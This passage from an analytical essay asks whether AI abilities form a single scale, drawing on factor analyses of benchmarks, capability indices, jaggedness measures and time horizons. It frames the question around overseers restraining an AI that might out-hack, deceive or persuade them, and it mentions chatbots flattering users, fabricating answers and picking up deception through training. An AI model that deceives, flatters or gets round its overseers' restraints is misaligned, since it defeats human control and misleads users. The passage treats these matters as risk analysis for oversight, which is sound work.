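The most ambitious attempt at a neutral scale is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that didn't depend on any species or culture, so they replaced the list of human abilities with every environment that a computer program could describe. An agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its intelligence is

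Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*μ*)

where *V*(*μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes *μ*. Simple environments have short programs and so get more weight.

The length of a program, however, depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter specify by choosing a "reference machine". They conceded that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that without this condition, a reference machine can be contrived so that an agent that does nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be ideally intelligent, can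 score close to zero. Nobody would choose such machines in practice, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, so setting the weights, which were meant to be neutral, still requires judgement.

Another problem would remain even if there were a natural reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments with programs of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments need longer programs.

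Leike and Hutter's paper also contains a result that poses a problem for Felten's argument. For any two agents that would behave differently at some point, one can construct an environment that leads both to the first point where they differ, then gives either one full reward forever and the other none. Each agent therefore does better than the other somewhere, and if every computable environment counts, no agent dominates any other. Likewise, a professional centre fielder does not dominate Felten if the list of skills includes games won by dropping the ball.

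Dominance therefore needs a limited list of abilities, and somebody has to draw it up. A commenter on Felten's post had much the same worry, that people know which skills make up playing centre field but don't have the same understanding of the skills that make up intelligence. The difficulty is smaller for overseers, who need to list only the abilities that could defeat the restraints they use. They may still miss some, but they have a basis for deciding what to include.

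### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend Kelly's side more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against what they call the linear model, which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point out that even forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" depend on this model, since exponential growth requires some quantity that grows.

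Critics have three objections to using "human-level intelligence" as a mark on this scale. The mark shifts, because people treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it, then decided it was not. It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. And it is arguably unprincipled, because it is hard to see why the things people are good at should define the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and people are bad at many things, such as abstract logic and remembering more than a few items at once.

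They think a formula would not help. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. They say this applies equally to formulas that heavily penalise serious weaknesses. GPT-5's scores of 58 and 24 per cent fit their description well.

This argument is convincing about intelligence in general, but less so when someone has a particular purpose. A firm hiring a translator has good reasons to weight languages above arithmetic. If only a software barrier keeps an AI off the internet, its overseers have good reasons to put most of the weight on hacking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that reducing intelligence to one number loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. If AI abilities turn out to be strongly correlated, Models X and Y will usually rank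 systems in nearly the same order, and the choice between them will matter much less.

In place of a single scale, they distinguish between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. AI is strange in both ways. Its abilities are uneven, and it can produce a superb insight and a ridiculous mistake even within one area.

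They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems". Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses the term for AIs like today's chatbots, which are general enough to combine material from many subjects but have both extreme strengths and serious deficits compared with people. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", an AI that would be indistinguishable from a normal human on cognitive tasks. Schneider thinks AI may never pass through strict AGI, which many people expect to arrive before superintelligence. Chatbots can already write ten pages in seconds, and no developer would slow them down just to match a person. Anyone who waits for a humanlike AI as the sign that superintelligence is near could therefore miss its approach.

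Some of the deficits she listed in early 2025 are not really gaps in ability, such as making up answers, telling users what they want to hear, and behaving erratically, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage. A chatbot that flatters its users may be able to give them the right answer. An overseer who counted flattery as a gap in ability would underestimate what the system could do.

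Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two lessons for testing. One is that a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself show that an AI lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that no person would notice and cause an image-recognition program to mislabel it completely. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics' view that such mistakes prove the programs understand nothing.

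A high score on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, IQ scores may go along with a wider set of abilities, but they may not in a machine that reaches its answers differently.

An AI that miscounts the letters in a word may still be able to find a flaw in the firewall meant to restrain it. But such mistakes are evidence that it is unreliable. If an AI makes a mistake on 5 per cent of steps and cannot correct itself, it will complete a twenty-step plan only about 36 per cent of the time.

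### Capabilities instead of intelligence

Some alignment researchers advise avoiding the word "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risks and talking about capabilities instead. Many people associate intelligence with consciousness or with being human, but an AI can be dangerous without either. They also associate it more with mathematical ability than with political skill, although skill at manipulating people may be the greater threat. Sceptics can always say that an impressive machine lacks "true" intelligence, but it is harder to dismiss a capability the machine has just demonstrated, such as breaking into a bank.

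Describing capabilities separately, instead of speaking of "intelligence", invites the question of why developers don't simply leave out deception. The usual answer is that training a system to be generally useful and to understand the world may produce deception as a side effect, even if nobody adds it deliberately. Explaining this requires describing what the capabilities have in common, and "intelligence" is a natural word for that. The change of vocabulary also doesn't solve the ranking problem. "More capable than its overseers" is just as ambiguous as "more intelligent than its overseers" unless the writer specifies which capabilities.

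Kelly's objection is a weak reason not to worry about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it. People control chimpanzees without surpassing them in every ability, which supports Sotala's reply to Kelly that an AI needs to be superhuman only in the dimensions that matter.

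Kelly and his successors refute the idea that there is one correct ranking of all minds. When each of two minds is better at something, their order depends on how much weight each ability gets, and no theory of intelligence has supplied weights that everyone must accept. But "smarter than humans" can still mean something. An AI at least as good as people at everything on an agreed list, and better at something, would rank ahead of them on any sensible weighting. Kelly predicts that no such AI will exist, but that needs separate evidence, because the existence of many dimensions doesn't show it.

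How often one mind dominates another depends on how closely their abilities are linked. If the abilities were independent and there were no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominates the other would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n abilities, which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. If the mind that was better at one ability were always better at the rest, one of the two would always dominate.

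## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

An AI model that does well on one test usually does well on others. For example, a company's new model tends to beat its old one at mathematics, programming and legal questions alike. This correlation is the best statistical evidence for treating capability as one quantity, and it makes dominance far more common than it would be if abilities were independent. But it comes from comparing models with each other, while the single-threshold claim is about how models compare with people. Even if abilities always rise together, they can pass human level at different times.

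### How researchers look for a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The scores in this example table are invented.

| | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Model Q | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Model R | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Model S | 80 | 80 | 70 |

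Two columns have a correlation of 1 if their scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Here the correlation is 0.84 between maths and coding, 0.85 between maths and law, and 0.59 between coding and law.

To summarise the three columns as one number per model, a researcher first rescales each column to have an average of zero and a variance (a measure of spread) of one. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled columns that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to one. In this table it accounts for 84 per cent of the total variance. Someone who knew only each model's value for this component could reconstruct most of the table, but would miss that Q is better than P at maths and coding but worse at law.

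If *p* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

The first principal component explains 8 per cent of the variance in scores on twelve unrelated tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, it explains 54 per cent, and at 0.8 it explains 82 per cent.

Factor analysis is a close relative of this method. It separates what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each, by writing a model's rescaled score on test *j* as

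*z*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ₁*f*₁ + … + *λ*ⱼₖ*f*ₖ + *ε*ⱼ

The *f*'s are the model's levels on *k* hidden factors, and the *λ*'s, called loadings, give the effect of each factor on the test. The last term covers measurement error and any skill that only this test measures. A factor is called general if it accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

The analyst still has to choose *k*. Even a table of random numbers has a first component that is larger than the rest, so a common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only components larger than those from random tables of the same size. Other rules keep more components, and the choice of rule matters a good deal.

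### How many factors do AI models have?

Psychologists have applied this kind of analysis to people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in human intelligence. People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger pattern in AI models. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies to leave 591, and compared their scores on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

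Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, too many for a person to answer without tiring, and longer tests give steadier scores and therefore higher correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than in people. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities. None involved spatial ability, and the three scores for specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they measured nearly the same thing. Even so, a single factor did not fit the data well, and Ilić and Gignac had to add a second, weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

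Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found a different number of factors in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They compared 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting the next word. Scores on the tasks still correlated at 0.56 on average, and with so few models the three factors fitted the data poorly. Models that had extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at next-word prediction, so a change in training can go along with a gain in one ability and a loss in another.

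In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extracted eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They kept factors that accounted for more variance than a single average test, and required the factors together to account for at least 85 per cent of the variance. The first rule is lenient, since many components of a 60-by-44 table of random numbers would pass it. They also assumed that the eight skills were uncorrelated, which would split any general factor among them. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

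The scale of the scores can matter as much as the rule. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used 19 subtests from the public leaderboard that Sha and Zhao had examined. On the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the subtests shared. Kearns then stretched the scale near its ends, so that going from 90 to 99 per cent counted for more than going from 50 to 59. This replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which accounted for 41 and 37 per cent of the shared variance.

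Kearns suspected that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in a model. Removing the effect of size reduced the average correlation between subtests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only some of the pattern. It does not explain why the dominant factor split, because the stretched scores gave nearly the same split whether or not the analysis accounted for size.

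| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 0.73 |
| Kearns | up to 4,576 | 19 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | not given |

A count of "three" or "eight" doesn't establish how many abilities AI has, because it depends on which tests and models the researcher includes and when the researcher decides to stop. The positive correlations are more robust, since they appear in different samples of models on different tests.

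### The general factor in 2026

Most of those models were small or are now old. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, repeated the analysis on a leaderboard that the testing company Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. Zhu kept the 421 model configurations that had enough scores. Each configuration is a model at one setting of how much it reasons before answering. Four of the twelve benchmarks resembled paid or practical work, such as professional assignments and banking procedures, and the rest covered science, general knowledge, technical coding, reading long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from those.

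The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the total variance. Parallel analysis clearly supported keeping only one factor. The first component explained as much variance as 9.53 average tests, while random tables rarely gave more than 1.79. The second component measured 0.91 on the same scale, below the 1.57 needed to keep it. Zhu also stretched the scale as Kearns had, but here it raised the first factor's share of the common variance, from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent.

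Correlations this high make dominance much more common. If twelve abilities were independent, one model would dominate the other in about one of every 2,048 randomly chosen pairs. If instead every pair of abilities correlated at 0.79 and scores followed a bell curve, this would happen in roughly two of every five pairs. "More capable" would then have a clear meaning for many pairs of models, though still not for most, and models of similar overall strength would be the hardest to rank.

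Some of the correlation may exist because scores rise over time. If developers improve their models at both coding and physics every year through separate efforts, the two scores will be strongly correlated across several years of models, even if coding scores don't predict physics scores among models released in the same month. To allow for this, Zhu fitted a straight line relating each benchmark's scores to release date, then repeated the factor analysis on each model's distance above or below the lines.

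The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. Zhu extracted three factors to measure this, since with only one its share would be 100 per cent by definition. The fall of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect, and the uncertainty was large enough to include no fall. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, the fall was 24.1 points. After the adjustment, parallel analysis still kept a single factor, so release dates probably explain part of the general factor but not all of it. The part they explain is still real, because newer models are better at many things.

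Zhu's other test gives some support to the view that there is more than one dimension. Zhu hid the scores on one of the work-like benchmarks and predicted them from the other eleven, first using a single index, their plain average, and then using three factors extracted from them. Zhu checked both sets of predictions on models that were not used in the fitting. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, the average explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81 per cent. Using the factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The factors also predicted scores better than the average did for seven of the eight other benchmarks.

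When Zhu used methods that combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the plain average instead of better, raising the squared error by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with another. Zhu trusts the linear methods more because they made smaller errors, which is reasonable, since 96 examples are few for a tree method to learn from. But the evidence for extra dimensions is modest and depends on favoring the linear methods.

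Parallel analysis can find only one factor even when several factors give better predictions. It tests whether a second factor is too large to be a fluke among 96 models, and a small but real factor could fail that test. The 23 per cent of variance that the average score left unexplained may matter more to overseers. If an AI were much better at hacking than its overall score suggested, the difference would be part of that variance.

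### Putting every benchmark on one scale

The best-known single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. It addresses a practical problem. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which links the two models through others that took overlapping sets of tests. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

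score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If its capability is one unit higher and *α*_b is 2, it should score 88 per cent. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

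They say that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71 per cent of the variance on average. The capability values also predicted models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. But the formula's errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one about images and geography, and Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

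Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a pattern in such misses. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, he reports that the first principal component of the data behind the index accounts for about half the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham could not explain this grouping until a colleague noticed that it matched the strengths and weaknesses of Claude models. The five models highest on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so he named it "Claudiness". The component is barely larger than chance would produce, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

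Burnham distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In his "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so developers can only raise everything together. In his "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Language models all start by learning to predict internet text, which *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) gives as a reason to expect something like the deep world. Burnham thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, and that developers' heavy spending on specialised training material is better evidence.

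The difference affects whether developers can restrain particular abilities. If the link between abilities is contingent, a developer could keep an AI poor at deception while improving its mathematics, but could also make it an outstanding hacker without raising its general score much. Neither would be possible if the link is deep.

The leading models of 2026 still have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have long done better than expected in software and worse than expected in mathematics, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for two recent models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two later models on Epoch's overall index and on single-field versions of it.

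| | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. It was the "most capable" model by the index, but it did not dominate its nearest rival.

A model at the top of the index may also be worse at a job than the people who do it. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 per cent in the first round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a test of six models, including their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two were at the top of the index, but none of the six met the standard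 Epoch expects of its employees.

A model can also come first on a set of work tasks and still be weak in one field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, finance and law, but call it bad at software engineering. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) give a general reason to be cautious about averages, which is that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

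### Why one factor allows many crossings

Suppose the general factor explained all the variation in models' scores, leaving none to Claudiness or anything else. Each model's general capability, *g*, would then determine everything it can do. Say its skill is *g* + 3 at proving theorems, *g* at hacking, and *g* − 3 at persuasion, and that people score 6 at all three. The numbers and the order of the skills are invented.

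| *g* | Theorems (*g* + 3) | Hacking (*g*) | Persuasion (*g* − 3) | At or above human level (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | none |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | theorems |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 | theorems, hacking |
| 9 | 12 | 9 | 6 | all three |

Across any set of such models, the three skills have a correlation of exactly 1, and the first component accounts for 100 per cent of the variance. A model with a higher *g* is better at all three skills. Yet the models pass human level at a different value of *g* for each skill (3, 6 and 9). When *g* is between 3 and 9, the AI is better than people at some skills and worse at others.

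Factor analysis can't detect this because it first subtracts each column's average, which removes the +3 and −3 constants that determine when each skill passes human level. The input table also has no row for people, so the result can't show how models compare with them.

More generally, let ability *i* be *a*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*g*, with *λ*ᵢ above zero, and let people's level be *h*ᵢ. The AI reaches that level when

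*g*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / *λ*ᵢ

There is a single crossing only if this ratio is the same for every ability. A perfect correlation does not make the ratios equal, since it holds for any values of *c*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ. Better tools for the overseers raise *h*ᵢ for some abilities and not others, which moves the crossings further apart or closer together.

The same calculation works for Epoch's index. If people score *h*_b on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, a model should match them at

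*C* = *D*_b + ln(*h*_b / (1 − *h*_b)) / *α*_b

Suppose two benchmarks both have *α*_b = 2. The first has a difficulty of 1.0 and people score 50 per cent on it, so models match them at a capability of 1.0. The second has a difficulty of 1.5 and people score 90 per cent, so models match them at 2.6. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, models would match people on the second benchmark nearly three years after the first. Hong and colleagues point out that developers often calibrate benchmarks to AI progress rather than human performance, so a rising index alone is little help in judging when models match people on either benchmark.

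A general factor is still useful to overseers. If it is strong, the crossings come in a fixed order along one scale, and overseers can use a harmless mathematics test to tell that hacking ability will soon reach human level. How much warning they get depends on how fast *g* rises. In the invented example, the first and last crossings are two years apart if *g* rises by three points a year, but only two months apart if it rises by three points a month. If progress is fast enough, the three crossings could be too close together for anyone to respond to them separately. The warning also depends on the next model following the same pattern, which a developer could break by training intensively for hacking.

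### What the tests leave out

A factor is general only across the tests used to find it. This kind of analysis has several conditions, one of which is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* gives conflicting factor counts as an example of what happens when researchers do not meet these conditions. Zhu's twelve benchmarks leave large gaps for someone guarding an AI. None of them measures whether a model can talk a cautious person into approving something, deceive an inspector, break into a defended network, hide its aims, or pursue a plan over several weeks.

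Some tests cover less than their names suggest. Ilić and Gignac included exam questions on computer security, but these were mixed into a score for miscellaneous knowledge, and answering them is very different from breaking into a computer. Kearns's "Web of lies" subtest is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. GDPx is a recent exception that includes a set of cybersecurity tasks.

Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often keep to tasks that are easy to grade. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code in seconds, but measuring persuasion properly requires people for the model to persuade, and measuring long plans takes time. To find out whether persuasion follows the general factor or forms one of its own, researchers would need to give several different persuasion tests to the same models that take the mathematics and coding tests. Adding only one persuasion test to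 the usual dozen would not be enough, because factor analysis treats whatever a single test measures alone like measurement error.

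## How uneven are current systems beside people, and will it last?

The tables used for factor analysis have no row for people, so they can't show how jagged a model is. Two newer methods compare models with people. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare a model's score on a test with the spread of human scores on the same test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can usually complete, based on the time people take to do it. Researchers have found large gaps between abilities with both methods. If such gaps last for years, overseers can plan around them, but if they close within months, an AI could surpass its overseers at nearly everything at once, and the single-threshold claim would be roughly right in practice.

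### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. They begin with the distance between a model's score and the human average, in units of the human spread:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's score on task *i*, *μ*ᵢ is the average human score, and *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people's scores differ. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model with a *z* of 1 does better than about 84 per cent of people.

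They then clip the result at a limit *C*, for which they suggest 3. Any *z* above 3 counts as 3, and any *z* below −3 counts as −3. Without clipping, one task at which AI is thousands of times better than people would swamp all the others, and a task that no person can do at all might give an infinite value. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped values *z*′ᵢ across *N* tasks:

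*J* = √( Σ (*z*′ᵢ − *z̄*′)² / *N* )

where *z̄*′ is their average. A model that is equally far from people on every task has an index of zero, whether it is better than people or worse.

Their worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests. The 2025 AIME is a 15-question American mathematics contest for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | Its *z* |
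|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). The newer model is better on average and less jagged, because it gained 1.49 in visual reasoning and only 0.30 in mathematics.

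Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and it shouldn't be read as a trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no room to improve at mathematics, since full marks on the AIME give a *z* of 2.50. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47. The index therefore had to fall as models approached full marks, regardless of what happened to abilities that neither test covers. The two tests also use different baselines. The mathematics score compares the model with people who are already good at mathematics, and the gap between the two abilities would look much wider if the comparison were with ordinary adults.

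Adding one task can reverse the result. Suppose both models also took a test of long-term memory and both had a *z* of −2. The index would then be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model more jagged.

Clipping also removes differences that matter to anyone guarding an AI. A system four standard deviations above people at hacking and a system forty above both count as 3, although the second is presumably much harder to contain. A system more than three standard deviations above people at everything has an index of zero, however much its lead varies from one ability to another. The index also doesn't show where a system is strong, so one that is superb at hacking and hopeless at persuasion can have the same index as one with the opposite strengths.

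The full list of unclipped *z* values would avoid these problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish a profile of a model's *z* values as well as the index, but they clip the values in the profile too, so it would show where a system is strong but not how far above 3 its peaks go. They also think that a model's peaks (its strongest abilities) and its floor (the minimum level it reaches across all of them) indicate different safety risks. But their human baseline is people working without tools. Overseers have tools, so the gap between them and the system may be smaller than the profile suggests, and may be smaller for some abilities than for others.

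### Time horizons in different domains

METR's measure needs no human average. It depends on how long skilled people take to finish each task. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

A task takes people time *t*, a model's time horizon is *h*, and *β* measures how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50 per cent when *t* equals *h*. On METR's original tasks, *β* averaged about 0.6. With that *β*, a model with a one-hour horizon should complete 35 per cent of two-hour tasks and 14 per cent of eight-hour tasks. It should complete 80 per cent of tasks that take people about 12 minutes.

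A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results. A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, so its performance was uneven even among tasks of similar length in related fields.

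In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison to nine benchmarks. METR relied almost entirely on published scores, which it combined with measured or estimated human completion times, and it warns that any single result is noisy. On software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months.

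Computer use was the outlier. On tests where a model has to operate ordinary programs or websites, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or somewhere between half a minute and five minutes. They were growing about as fast as the others but were around two years behind. The developers of one test traced 75 per cent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on a test that gave them the structure of each web page as text.

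Growth rates varied as well. The horizon for contest mathematics doubled about every three months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, it had only one group of abilities with very short horizons, so it could not tell whether abilities that start far behind tend to catch up.

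A time horizon makes no sense for some abilities. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67 per cent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which mostly shows that a long video isn't much harder than a short one. The same could be true of persuasion, since nobody has established that an argument that takes a skilled person a day to prepare is harder for an AI than one that takes ten minutes.

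METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its nine benchmarks leave out most of what managers and nurses do, for example. They also consist of artificial tasks that a program can usually score, and METR thinks real tasks are harder.

### Horizons in late 2026

By 2026 METR needed harder tasks, because its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours had become unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a new set. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

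Models did much worse when METR gave them tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports both results. These are only two tasks, and the staff who judged the test designs have unusually high standards for that kind of work. Still, if a model can do more than three days of a programmer's work but can't design one useful test, its abilities are very uneven.

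The unevenness also appears within a single job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its internal AI agents, which completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. But they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). So "good at coding" is too broad a description, even though coding is supposed to be AI's strongest area.

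According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the benchmark horizons do not apply very far to real work. Naam compared data that OpenAI and Google have released on tasks inside the two companies with horizons extrapolated from the models' general capability scores. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

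The size of that ratio is open to doubt. Naam compares real tasks with an extrapolation, METR has not tested every model itself, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The direction is easier to believe, because METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that AI performance drops substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole result. A 27-hour horizon thus measures an AI's peak and does not mean the AI can do any three-day job.

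### Easy questions

Another Google group, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), looked for weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. Each original had to be simple, need no expertise, and make a wrong answer look absurd. At least one of five leading models from early or mid-2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

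The five best of the 18 models tested got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the question variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best of them, with 92.4 per cent. The weakest model's consistent performance was 80 points below its best.

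Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time if its mistakes are independent. But the mistakes were concentrated in visual questions, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with those than with text. This fits DeepMind's earlier example, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the human average only on visual puzzles.

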